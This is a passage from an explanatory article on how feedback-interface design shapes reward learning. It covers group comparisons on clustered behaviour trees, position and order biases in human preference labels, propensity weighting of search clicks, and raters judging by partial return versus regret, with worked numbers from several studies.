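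| Between their farthest members | 7 with 12 | {0, 3} and {7, 12} |

If a rater compares the two branches, the farthest-member rule can produce labels comparing the 7 with the 0 and with the 3. The nearest-member rule produces neither, even though the behaviours and distances are the same. The choice of rule, which raters never see, can therefore determine which comparisons enter the training data.

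Kompatscher and colleagues chose the tree over a map partly because the rater has to find and circle the groups on a map, which takes time and introduces mistakes, while a tree comes with groups of every size. They also tested how uniform the groups were by comparing, in ten cases, the tree's clusters with clusters that a program found on PCA and t-SNE maps. True rewards varied less within the tree's clusters than within those from PCA (p = 0.0001) or t-SNE (p = 0.0016).

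Less variation in reward means fewer wrong labels, so this is a relevant test. But the maps used the same time-aligned distances as the tree, while CLRVis also used the reward model's embedding, so the result doesn't show that the tree would beat CLRVis's maps. Similar movements may also match similar rewards unusually well for these robots, because their rewards depend largely on how the body moves. If the reward depended on a small detail, such as a damaging torque in one joint, a cluster of similar movements could contain both good and bad ones. The test also requires the true rewards, which nobody would have in a real project.

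### The exploration view and the comparison view

The screen shows the tree as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and the segments outside it are the clusters that contain it. The rater can click an outer segment to select a whole cluster, or an innermost segment to add or remove a single behaviour. The two selected groups then appear as sets of videos in a separate comparison view. There the rater can remove videos or move them to the other group, as in the repair of groups A and B above, before choosing the better set.

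Curved lines across the middle of the rings link pairs of behaviours. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, and coloured lines mark those the rater has already made, with different colours at the preferred and unpreferred ends. Kompatscher and colleagues left the reward model's predictions off the screen so that raters would follow their own preferences. But they displayed past choices, partly to help raters remember what they had preferred. Seeing these choices should make raters more consistent, but it could also lead them to repeat an early mistake. The study didn't separate these effects.

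The rings show nothing about a behaviour until the rater selects it, so raters choose groups by position in the tree. Kompatscher and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest showing representative clips from each group. One participant asked for a preview beside the mouse pointer. The layout also works best with fewer than 200 behaviours per round, and the researchers doubt it would scale to language models.

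Even with all the videos in view, raters may have trouble seeing what a group has in common. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports an experiment on a related task, in which people compared examples to come up with features for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Comparing sets of examples helped only when people saw visual summaries instead of the raw data. Raters may therefore find it hard to judge groups shown as two rows of raw video.

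### How the program suggests groups

Like Christiano and colleagues' system, the tool uses disagreement among three reward models to choose its suggestions. For a pair of groups, the score is

score = disagreement between groups / (r × disagreement within groups + ε)

The disagreement between groups is the variance in the models' predictions, averaged over all pairs with one behaviour from each group. The disagreement within groups is the same average, taken over pairs inside each group. The factor r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

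For example, suppose the disagreement is 0.08 between two groups and 0.02 within them. Two groups of four have a score of about 4, while a group of eight and a group of two have a score of about 1 because r is 4 for that pair. The program recommends the pair of groups with the highest score.

A high score means that the models disagree about how the groups compare but agree about the behaviours inside each one. Those behaviours can still differ greatly in quality. If all three models already agree that the 9 in group A is much better than the 1, the disagreement within the group is low and the score can be high. The judgment will then produce the false labels from the worked example, which will push the models away from correct predictions.

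### The simulation

Kompatscher and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each task and method. Simulated raters made 400 comparisons in one of three ways:

- Pairs: the program chose two behaviours on which the reward models disagreed.
- Program-chosen groups: the program chose two groups of up to eight behaviours by the score above.
- Rater-chosen groups: the simulated rater chose the groups, using their true average rewards to cover the range from bad to good evenly.

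The table shows the average true reward of the final policies. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Pairs | Program-chosen groups | Rater-chosen groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| Cheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| Mountain car | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| Grid world | 762 | 712 | 770 |

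Rater-chosen groups beat pairs on every task, though only by about 1% on the two simplest, mountain car and grid world. The results also varied a lot between runs. On the cheetah task, the standard deviation for rater-chosen groups was 1,583, more than the average reward.

The researchers put the rewards on a common scale to combine the tasks. They report that rater-chosen groups scored 69.34% higher than pairs (p = 0.009) and program-chosen groups 41.3% higher (p = 0.11). These percentages are probably differences on the common scale rather than ratios of reward, because the reported gap between the two group methods, 28.04%, is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3.

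The methods also produced different numbers of labels from the 400 comparisons: 400 for pairs, 690 for rater-chosen groups and 1,209 for program-chosen groups. So the researchers reran the simulation with the same number of labels for each method.

| Method | Mean normalised reward, equal labels |
| --- | --- |
| Rater-chosen groups | 0.920 |
| Pairs | 0.582 |
| Program-chosen groups | −0.003 |

With the number of labels held equal, program-chosen groups did significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.035). This fits the earlier argument that labels from one judgment contain overlapping information. In the main simulation, each judgment on program-chosen groups produced at least three labels on average, so the same number of labels came from far fewer judgments. Kompatscher and colleagues call the equal-labels test unrealistic because group comparisons are meant to produce more labels per judgment.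 That objection is fair if the goal is to measure efficiency, but the test does show that a label from a group was less useful than a label from a separate judgment.

Rater-chosen groups still performed better than pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078). The simulated rater also had the advantage of choosing groups by their true rewards, while a real rater has to find good and bad behaviours by clicking through the tree. No condition used true rewards to choose pairs, so the gain could come from knowing what to compare rather than from comparing groups.

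The simulated raters also skipped groups whose rewards overlapped too much, which removes many of the comparisons that would produce wrong labels. A real rater might not notice the overlap. The simulated raters didn't look at a screen, so the results apply to the groups and the choice of comparisons, not to the rings or the lines.

### Ten experts with the real interface

Kompatscher and colleagues then asked ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning to train the hopping robot with both interfaces. Each person spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface, in seven three-minute rounds, and the order of the interfaces varied between people. The researchers told them to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time when using the group interface.

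| Result | Pairs | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The difference in reward was not statistically significant. The group interface produced the better policy for seven of the ten people. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes the improvement as up to 60% and notes that the number of test subjects was limited. But 60% is the difference between the two averages, and some people did much better or worse.

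The 86.7% increase is in labels rather than decisions. If each decision about groups produced three labels, 187 labels would come from about 62 decisions, so people may have made fewer decisions with the group interface than with pairs. Although the error rate fell, the number of errors rose, from about 13 in every 100 labels from pairs to about 20 in the corresponding 187 labels from groups. The number of correct labels also rose, from 87 to about 167, so the extra errors may be worth accepting.

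People who can choose what to compare may also choose easier comparisons. The pairs interface showed them behaviours on which the reward models disagreed, and those can be hard for people too. An error rate two points lower therefore doesn't show that people judged groups more accurately than they would have judged equally difficult pairs.

Nine of the ten participants found the group interface efficient, but they rated it harder to use. The participant whose session produced the best policy described it as "more cognitively demanding", although it also allowed more comparisons at once. Each participant had 30 minutes of training first, and the researchers conclude that raters need to concentrate and be well trained. A hurried rater can introduce more wrong labels with groups than with pairs, because each careless judgment produces several labels.

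The researchers also told participants what to reward, using the same two criteria that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, movement to the right and then height. Both are easy to see in a video, and the clustering can pick them up from the robot's positions. Setting the criteria in advance makes it possible to count errors, but it leaves out a large part of normal feedback, where raters have to work out which differences matter. If the tree separates behaviours by posture, for example, a rater without instructions might start to reward posture.

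Three demonstrations had no predefined reward. The researchers taught the cheetah to stand up with 601 labels, the walker to do the splits with 616 and the hopper to do a double backflip with 1,032, taking 34 to 40 minutes for each. The method can therefore teach behaviours that nobody has written a reward formula for, but the raters in these demonstrations had designed the interface and already had a clear goal.

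None of these studies isolates the effect of the layout. The two interfaces in the expert study differed in the size of the groups, the tree, the rater's control over comparisons, the display of past choices and the way judgments became labels. No condition changed only the clustering, so the size of a different tree's effect on the learned reward is unknown.

### When the view changes what people label

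Research on data labelling comes closer to separating these effects. In visual-interactive labelling, a person looks at a chart or map of the data and chooses which items to label, while in active learning the program chooses. The labels in these studies are categories, such as which digit a picture shows, and are used to train a classifier.

Chegini, Bernard and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive visual labelling versus active learning*, showed nine people with machine learning experience the same data in three views:

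- a similarity map made with t-SNE
- a grid of scatterplots, one for each pair of features
- parallel coordinates, where each feature is a vertical axis and each item is a line across all of them

One dataset had 200 handwritten digits, and the other had 192 countries in four income groups. In each view, people chose 30 items to label, one at a time, and the program supplied the correct category for each. Any difference between the resulting classifiers therefore came from the choice of items, not from labelling mistakes.

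The similarity map led to the most accurate classifiers on both datasets. People using it tended to start at the centre of each visible cluster, which gave the classifier typical examples of each category. With parallel coordinates, they chose peaks and valleys, but peaks more often, so on the country data they started with extreme countries and neglected the middle-income ones. Many also chose whatever was in the middle of the screen. In the grid of scatterplots, they often picked plots near the centre and ignored the outer ones.

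This is direct evidence that a layout can change a trained model by changing which items people pick, even when every label is correct. The study was small and used a classifier rather than a reward model, but the mechanism should apply to reward models too. A rater who explores a tree or map of behaviours and picks the extremes will leave the middle of the reward scale poorly covered.

In all three views, Chegini and colleagues also saw that people assumed an item close to a cluster belonged there and didn't select it. The classifier then got no correction for items that looked typical but weren't. In group comparisons, people could miss the 1 in group A in the same way.

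All three views beat active learning over the first 30 labels, although on the digits active learning caught up as the number of labels grew. But active learning often did worse than random choice in this test, because it starts with too little data to choose useful examples. Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing visual-interactive labeling with active learning*, found that people can do better than active learning if the map separates the categories well. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) summarises the same experiment less favourably, reporting that active learning was more effective overall, while visual labelling was more efficient and did particularly well on simple tasks and at the start. A good view therefore seems most useful early on, before the reward model can sensibly suggest what to label.

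Showing people the same view may also lead them to label the same items. *Individual User Results*, a supplement to a study of labelling names in text as people, organisations and so on, compares a scatterplot with a plain list. People labelled far more items with the scatterplot, and their choices overlapped considerably more. Labels combined by majority vote were 92.5% accurate with the scatterplot and 95.4% accurate with the list. Some of the overlap would occur by chance because people labelled more items. But if the layout caused part of it, adding raters would improve coverage less than expected.

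### Spreading one label to many items

Labelling tools also use clusters to apply one decision to many items. *Towards Rapid Interactive Machine Learning* (Arendt, Saldanha and colleagues, 2019) describes CHISSL, a tool that builds a tree by hierarchical clustering and gives each unlabelled item the category of the nearest labelled item in the tree. A single label can therefore spread along a whole branch. In the paper's user study, people were more accurate with CHISSL than with an equivalent active learning tool.

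CHISSL hides the tree and shows actual pictures or text snippets, because dots would hide the details people need to spot mistakes. Each row of the screen is one category and shows an example the user has labelled, up to five typical items the program has put in the same category, and one "borderline" item that is very different from the labelled examples. A tool for comparing groups of behaviours could likewise show the least typical member of each group before the rater decides. In group A, that might be the 1, provided it also moves differently from the others.

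Other tools ask people to confirm groups before the labels spread. *cVIL* (2024) shows the items the program has assigned to one category and lets the user label many at once. In its user study, people labelled more accurately with cVIL than with a visual tool built around single items. A follow-up, *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025), warns that clusters can become unstable and inaccurate when many categories interact. *DECODE* (2026) has users check the predictions its classifiers disagree on before it spreads them.

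These results probably make group labelling look safer than it would be for rewards. If every picture in a group shows a cat, the label "cat" is right for each one, and labelling them together loses nothing relevant to classification. But rewards come in degrees, so even a group of good behaviours usually contains better and worse ones, and a group comparison does not record how they rank.

### Groups that raters make themselves

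In the tools above, a program proposes the groups. People can also create their own, which helps because they often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen many examples. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" might label the first cat poster "cat", then see several more and decide that posters shouldn't count.

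Experts' labelling standards shift too. Amershi reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81.7% of the time, which means each person changed about 37 labels on average. For six of the nine, a statistical test showed that the changes went mainly in one direction, so they reflected a shift in the standard and not just random slips.

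Structured labelling lets people sort items within the main categories into groups they create and name, such as "cat posters" or "lions". They can merge and split these groups, and if they change their mind about posters, they can move the whole group at once. Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling, and Amershi adds that they revised their labels significantly more often. The grouping helped by making earlier decisions visible and easy to change. An assisted version also recommended groups for new items and showed similar items, which reintroduces the program's measure of similarity, though only as advice.

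*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses the same problem among many labellers. When guidelines are incomplete, people interpret the same category differently, and screening out careless workers doesn't help because careful workers disagree too.

Raters of behaviour can change their standards in the same way. Someone might reward every upright robot in the first round, then decide in the third that a stiff, motionless stance is bad. By then, the early group comparisons may have produced hundreds of labels. The coloured lines in the radial tree would show the rater those earlier choices, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't describe a way to undo them.

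## Position on the screen and order over time

A rater whose standards never change can still favour an answer because of its position on the screen, which is called position bias. What the rater saw earlier can also change a judgment, which is called an order effect. The two are separate, because an interface can change which side each answer appears on independently of the sequence of questions.

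### Adding the side to the preference model

The Bradley–Terry formula ignores position, but one extra number, b, is enough to include it:

P(right chosen) = logistic(r(right) − r(left) + b)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns log odds into a probability. When b = 0, this is the ordinary formula. When b is positive, raters favour the right side regardless of what appears there. This preference is one part of what Xing calls the default.

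If two answers are equally good, their scores cancel and only b remains. If raters choose the answer on the right 52.5% of the time in that case, then b = log(52.5/47.5), or about 0.10, so being on the right has the same effect as an extra 0.10 points of reward. The bias matters less when one answer is clearly better. If the answer on the right is ahead by 3 points, raters choose it 95.3% of the time without the bias and 95.7% with it.

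The effect on the learned reward depends on how the interface assigns the sides. If it assigns them at random, a small bias b barely changes the learned reward. An answer that is 1 point better wins 75.0% of the time on the right and 71.1% on the left. The average is 73.1%, the same (to one decimal place) as with no bias, and the fitted gap is 0.998 instead of 1. The learned reward ranks the two answers correctly however large b is, because the better answer wins more often on each side than the worse one would on that side.

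But if the right side always shows the new model's answers and the left side the old model's, every comparison includes b, and the fitted gap is the true gap plus b. Adding raters doesn't reduce this error. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no information about position, so it attributes b to whatever distinguishes the new model's answers, such as their length or bold text. Training then produces more of that feature. If the new answers appear on the right only 70% of the time, they gain about 0.4b.

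### How strongly people favour a side

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses, without allowing ties, and averaged the three most similar verdicts. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%; in the rest, the average rounded to zero. Without those tasks, the split is 53.3 to 46.7, which would make b about 0.13.

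Most of the 5.1-point difference came from "slightly better" ratings. Response 2 was rated slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a gap of 3.7 points. A side bias would produce this pattern, since b has the most influence when the answers are nearly equal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read later may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. When people rated each response's helpfulness separately, Response 2 again scored higher more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%. Response 2 may have been better more often, or a side bias may affect ratings as well as comparisons. The 0.13 figure is therefore not a reliable measure of position bias.

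*PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion, has a clearer case of the same problem. The correct answer came second in most of the examples its human annotators saw, so if they tended to choose the second option, they could simply have been choosing correctly.

Copilot Arena avoids this ambiguity by randomizing the order. This code editor extension shows programmers two AI-written completions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who chose the top completion 86% of the time. That makes b at least log(86/14), or about 1.8, in favour of the top, because differences in quality pull the overall split towards even.

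Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that the choice wasn't automatic, so the easier keystroke may not explain why users favored it. Choosing the bottom one took 9 seconds. Users took longer to choose the bottom one when the two completions were similar, but not to choose the top one. Perhaps many users read the top completion, found it good enough and never compared it closely with the other.

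Some users may also take the order as advice. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of programmers using an AI assistant, describes participants who believed the assistant's suggestions were ranked. One of them inspected the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair warn in *Studying Biases in Visualization Research* that people can mistake the first item on a list for a recommendation even when nobody intended one.

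### What random sides can't repair

With a position bias as large as Copilot Arena's, randomizing the order still preserves the ranking of completions but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one completion is better by 1 point and the bias, b, is 1.8. The better completion wins 94% of the time when it is on top and 31% of the time when it is below, or 63% on average. A reward model fitted without a term for position would learn a gap of 0.52 instead of 1.

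*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses Copilot Arena's data but keeps only the votes for the second completion, on the reasoning that people may accept the first one with little thought. Whether this helps depends on where the bias comes from. One possibility is that every user leans towards the top by 1.8. Another is that 72% of votes go to the top without any comparison, while the other 28% are fair. Both produce an 86% share for the top when the completions are equally good, but they lead to different fitted gaps when the true gap is 1:

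| Source of the bias | Gap from all votes | Gap from votes for the second only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every user leans towards the top | 0.52 | 1.69 |
| 72% of votes involve no comparison | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the filter exaggerates the gap, because a weak completion in the bottom position almost never overcomes the lean, while a strong one sometimes does. In the second case, the filter removes exactly the right votes. The decision times suggest that real users fall somewhere between the two.

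Some reward models read both answers together, so they can learn to judge an answer by its position. For these models, Wang and colleagues added a copy of each comparison with the two answers swapped and the label changed to match. This stops a model from using position as a clue, but if raters favoured an answer because it appeared second, both copies still record that answer as better.

### Grids of images

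With more than two options, position can mean distance from a reference point instead of left or right. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) paid people in Baltimore to judge which Hubble Space Telescope images looked alike. In the first round, each page showed a reference image and 15 others, and people marked every one that looked similar to the reference. In later rounds, they picked the most similar image out of six, then out of three.

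People favoured images placed nearer to the reference. The bias was larger when the options were similar, as the side term predicts, but it had little effect on the final results. The project collected nearly 850,000 comparisons, so it could average over many placements and reviewers.

White and Peek also hid a copy of the reference image among the options on 3% of pages. Reviewers found it 96.3% of the time in the first round but only 84.7% in the last, where the other options closely resembled it and the images could be rotated. If people sometimes miss the same picture among three candidates, position could well influence subtler choices.

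### When an even split means nothing

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three well-known sets of human preferences into 27,734 comparisons. They report that the position of the responses was randomized and that people preferred the second response, Response B, almost exactly 50% of the time, which seems to show that people have no position bias.

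The even split between A and B can't rule out a position bias, however large, because Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the letters at random while merging the existing data, after people had already voted. Even if every rater had always chosen the answer on the left, random relabelling would have turned half of those choices into A and half into B. If the letters had matched the original positions, a bias like the 53.3% in HelpSteer2-Preference would have stood out clearly, since with that many comparisons chance alone would move the share by only about 0.6 points either way.

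AI judges saw the responses with A first and B second, so the rate at which they chose each one measures position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose B 61.2% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that showing AI judges every pair in both orders moves their preference rates closer to an even split.

If A and B were the positions that raters actually saw, an even split would show that the average bias was near zero, but opposite biases could still cancel out. If half the raters have b = 0.5 and the other half have b = −0.5, the overall share is 50%, although each rater clearly favours one side. The same could happen between types of question, for example if raters favour the first of two long essays and the second of two short jokes. If each rater handles one subject, biases that cancel out overall could still distort the scores within each subject.

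### Ranked search results

Search engines are the best-studied example of layout affecting a learned score. An engine can use clicks to learn which results are useful, but it also controls where those results appear, and people click the top results partly because they see them first. If the engine treats every click as a sign that a result is useful, an early ranking can reinforce itself, much like the loop between a behaviour map and its reward model.

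In eye-tracking experiments published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues found that people looked at the first two search results about equally often but clicked the first one far more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, people still clicked the top one more often.

A simple way to describe clicks is the examination model, which separates seeing a result from wanting it:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(click if examined)

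The first factor depends on the layout and the second on the result. Inverse propensity weighting removes the first factor by dividing each click by the propensity, which is the chance that the user examined a result at that rank. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 searches.

| | Result A | Result B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a user examines it | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a click if examined | 20% | 40% |
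| Clicks | 180 | 120 |
| Clicks divided by the propensity | 200 | 400 |

Weighting the clicks shows that B is twice as useful as A to people who see it, even though A got more raw clicks. B's 400 weighted clicks are the number it would have received if every user had examined it.

The method assumes that the chance of examining a result depends only on its rank, so a striking headline that draws users to rank 4 would violate this assumption. Every rank must also have some chance of being seen, because no weight can recover clicks on results that nobody looked at. Finally, the engine needs accurate propensities. If it used 60% for rank 4, B's weighted total would be 200 and the two results would appear equal. An engine can estimate the propensities by sometimes moving a result to another rank and comparing its clicks in each position.

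The fourth assumption is that rank doesn't affect people once they have looked. The eye-tracking findings contradict this, because people favoured the first result over the second even though they looked at both. Dividing clicks by the chance of examination would hardly change the comparison between the two, so the extra clicks that come from trust in the ranking would remain.

Large weights also add noise. B's estimate of 400 has a standard error of about 34, compared with 14 for A's estimate of 200. If users examined a result only 1% of the time, one stray click would count as 100 clicks.

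When raters choose items from a long list or a map, an item's position on the screen can affect whether they pick it. In a labelling experiment by Chegini and colleagues, many people picked whatever was in the middle of the screen. Designers who know how often raters examine each region could give more weight to items picked from neglected regions.

Position bias is harder to correct in forced comparisons than in search clicks. A search result that nobody examines gets no click, but a forced choice produces a verdict even when the rater hasn't read both answers. Suppose raters examine the first answer in a list 90% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, independently. Only 27% of the verdicts between those two would come from raters who had examined both. Weighting would amplify the uninformed verdicts along with the informed ones, unless the interface also recorded which answers the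 rater had opened.

### What the rater saw before

Randomizing the sides does not stop the previous question from affecting the next answer. Psychologists distinguish two such effects. In priming, an earlier stimulus changes how people perceive a later one. In anchoring, it gives them a reference point for judging the later one. A robot's wobble might be easier to notice after another wobbling robot (priming), or seem mild after ten robots that fell over (anchoring).

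Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair (2017), in *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, tested both on a task close to reading a behaviour map. People rated how separable two classes of dots were in scatterplots, from 1 to 5. From a pilot with 200 plots, the researchers chose one that people agreed was clearly separable, one that was clearly not, and an ambiguous one whose ratings varied widely.

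In one study, 196 participants saw one of the clear plots and then the ambiguous one. The clear plot made no difference in the first trial but had a small effect in the second. The researchers suspected that two training tasks at the start had given everyone a common reference point, so they removed the training and repeated the study with 243 people. This time, average ratings of the ambiguous plot differed by about two-thirds of a point depending on which plot came first, and the first ratings also affected later ones.

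That study compared different groups of people. To see whether one person's ratings shift from plot to plot, Calero Valdez and colleagues collected 28,544 judgments from 64 people, some of whom made up to 1,000 each. A simplified version of the result was:

rating = 0.6 + 1.0 × distance between classes now + 0.1 × distance in the previous plot

The distances run from 0 to 4. A plot with a distance of 1.5 would therefore get 2.1 after a plot with completely mixed classes and 2.5 after a very well separated one. The current plot matters ten times as much as the previous one, but the influence of the previous plot doesn't disappear with practice.

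Calero Valdez and colleagues note in their chapter that many social psychology experiments have failed to replicate, and they urge caution about priming in particular. Their own studies are less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the effect was on simple visual ratings and the last study had thousands of repeated measurements. Still, they conclude only that such effects exist "under certain circumstances".

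These participants gave ratings, but comparisons are partly protected from the effect of earlier items. If the previous question makes a rater more generous and both answers in the next pair gain 0.4 points, the difference between them is unchanged, and so is the Bradley–Terry probability. A system that learns from ratings would pass the extra 0.4 on to the reward model. Comparisons lose this protection when the earlier item changes what the rater looks for. A rater who has just seen a robot strain its knee may check the knees in the next pair, which will count against only the robot with the bent knee.

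### Numbers, tutorials and text as anchors

A number seen beforehand can act as an anchor, just as an earlier item of the same kind can. In *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics*, Cho, Wesslen and colleagues asked 81 people to estimate how many protests took place in California over two weeks in November 2016. Participants could explore Twitter data for about 25 minutes in a tool with a map, a calendar and other views. Before starting, half considered whether the number was higher or lower than 8, and the other half whether it was higher or lower than 152. The first group's final estimates averaged 21.1, and the second group's averaged 52.7.

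The result is striking because people could see the data the whole time. It suggests caution about showing a score beside a behaviour, as in the robotics study where raters saw each clip's total score. However, seeing a number sways a numerical estimate more easily than a choice between two clips, and Cho and colleagues didn't test choices.

They also tested a visual anchor by showing one group a training video that began with the map and the other a video that began with the calendar. Those who started with the map spent significantly more time on it afterwards, while the calendar group's behavior varied. The video had no detectable effect on the final estimates. A tutorial could similarly influence which parts of a feedback interface raters explore. If raters choose their own comparisons, that could affect the training data even when each individual judgment stays the same.

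Text can set expectations too. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension*, Wang, Sun and Szafir (2026) showed charts and paragraphs from New York Times stories, one after the other, to 60 participants online and eight in person, and asked for a summary after each. People who saw the chart first described a variety of patterns and possible causes, then used the text to refine them. People who read the text first mostly treated the chart as confirmation, and it had little effect on their summaries.

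Some feedback tools give raters a summary or a guideline for the comparison. If raters behave like these readers, one who reads "answer A is more accurate" before the answers may look for evidence that it is true, while one who reads the answers first may notice something the summary omits. Both raters would have the same information. The study had no right or wrong judgments, so it can't show which order leads to better ones.

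### Order in labelling tasks

Labelling tasks show order effects as well. In 2024, Jacob Beck and colleagues reported that when people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language, their judgments changed with the order of the tweets. Whether a tweet is hateful or offensive is a matter of degree, as judgments of AI behaviour often are.

*In Automation We Trust* tested sequences that an active learning program might produce. Each of 605 participants first checked a program's labels on 25 pictures of dogs, supposedly to train it, and then accepted or changed its labels on 25 more. The second set always mixed easy and hard pictures. Only the first set differed:

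| First 25 pictures | Labels changed in the second set |
| --- | --- |
| Only ones the program was unsure of | 22% |
| Unsure to sure | 18% |
| Random | 17% |
| Sure to unsure | 17% |
| Only ones it was sure of | 11% |

Reversing the order made hardly any difference, but people who had seen only uncertain cases changed twice as many labels as those who had seen only confident ones. The program was a simulation that learned nothing from its users, so it was equally good in every group, and the gap between them came from people's trust in it.

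Standard active learning corresponds to the top row, so its raters may come to think the program is worse than it is. That would matter much more for an interface that shows the program's predictions or suggestions than for one that shows only the behaviours. The experiment measured changes to labels and trust, but did not measure what a program learned from them.

### When the program chooses the sequence

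If an interface shows questions in random order, the previous question is not systematically related to the current one. Carry-over between them then adds noise, which averages out over many raters. Active learning removes this safeguard because the program chooses each question partly from earlier answers.

If the formula from the scatterplot study applies to ratings of robots, it suggests how large the order effect could be. Two behaviours with a quality of 2 on the same 0-to-4 scale would each get an average rating of 2.8 in random order, with each following good and bad behaviours equally often. If the program usually asked about the first after excellent behaviours (4) and the second after terrible ones (0), their ratings would be 3.0 and 2.6. A reward model fitted to these ratings would learn a difference of 0.4 between equally good behaviours.

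Ratings could shift over time even if the program works correctly. Early in training, a hopping robot mostly falls over, so raters see a wobbly hop after a long run of falls. In later rounds, they see the same kind of hop after smooth ones. Their ratings would then reflect the stage of training as well as the quality of the hop. Comparing pairs of clips would cancel much of this shift, provided that it affects both clips equally.

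Active learning also makes position bias more harmful, because it often selects close pairs. Suppose one completion is better by only 0.2 points. With no bias, it wins 55.0% of votes. With random order and Copilot Arena's bias of 1.8, it wins 52.4%. A program that ignores which side each completion appeared on therefore needs about four times as many votes to detect the difference with the same confidence.

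A program that selects questions by how much reward models disagree may not detect a consistent bias. If the new model's answers always appear on the side of the screen that raters favour, three reward models fitted to different samples of the votes will all overrate those answers in the same way. Their scores will be similar, so disagreement will not lead the program to ask about those answers again.

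## The question, the number of options and the answer controls

Two raters can watch the same clips in the same positions and order and still choose differently because the interface asked them different questions. The delivery-vehicle study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is the most direct evidence that changing the question can affect the learned reward. In the study's game, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. If it hits a sheep, it loses 50 points and the trip ends. The researchers taught all the raters these values first, so they were all supposed to want the same thing. The experiments changed how the raters used these values to make their choices.

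### Partial return and regret

Raters compared two short routes, usually of three moves each, which often stopped before the goal. There are at least two sensible ways to judge such a route:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards the vehicle earned along the route.
- Regret is how much the route reduced the best total the vehicle could have reached from its starting point.

When moves have predictable results,

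regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from the end of the route)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so its best total is 50 − 5 = 45. (The routes here are invented, and their coins disappear once collected.)

| Route | Partial return | Best it can still earn | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: three moves towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| B: three moves away from it, collecting two coins | −1 | 42 | 4 |

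In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who judges by partial return chooses A over B 12% of the time, while one who judges by regret does so 98% of the time.

Most RLHF programs assume partial return. If raters actually judge by regret, 98% of them choose A, and the program estimates that A's three moves earned 4 points more than B's, when they really earned 2 points less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that rewards learned from this mismatch score each move by how much worse it is than the best move available. A vehicle trained on those scores can still drive well on the same map, but the scores depend on where the goal is, so they would mislead it on a map with the goal somewhere else.

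### Numbers, training and wording

The researchers tried three ways to bring raters' choices closer to the rule that the program assumes.

- Showing numbers: 39 raters saw each route's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers.
- Training raters: ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret, with practice questions and feedback. Ten others learned neither. The trained groups also got a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment doesn't separate training from wording.
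- Rewording the question: three groups of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to favour partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to favour regret).

Two follow-up experiments had ten raters per group. In one, raters trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game. The other tested wording in a delivery game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place.

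The table shows how often raters chose the route the rule favours and whether the learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's.

| Change | Rule | Control group | Changed group | Near-optimal driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| Numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
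| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| Wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| Wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| Wording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| Wording, tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

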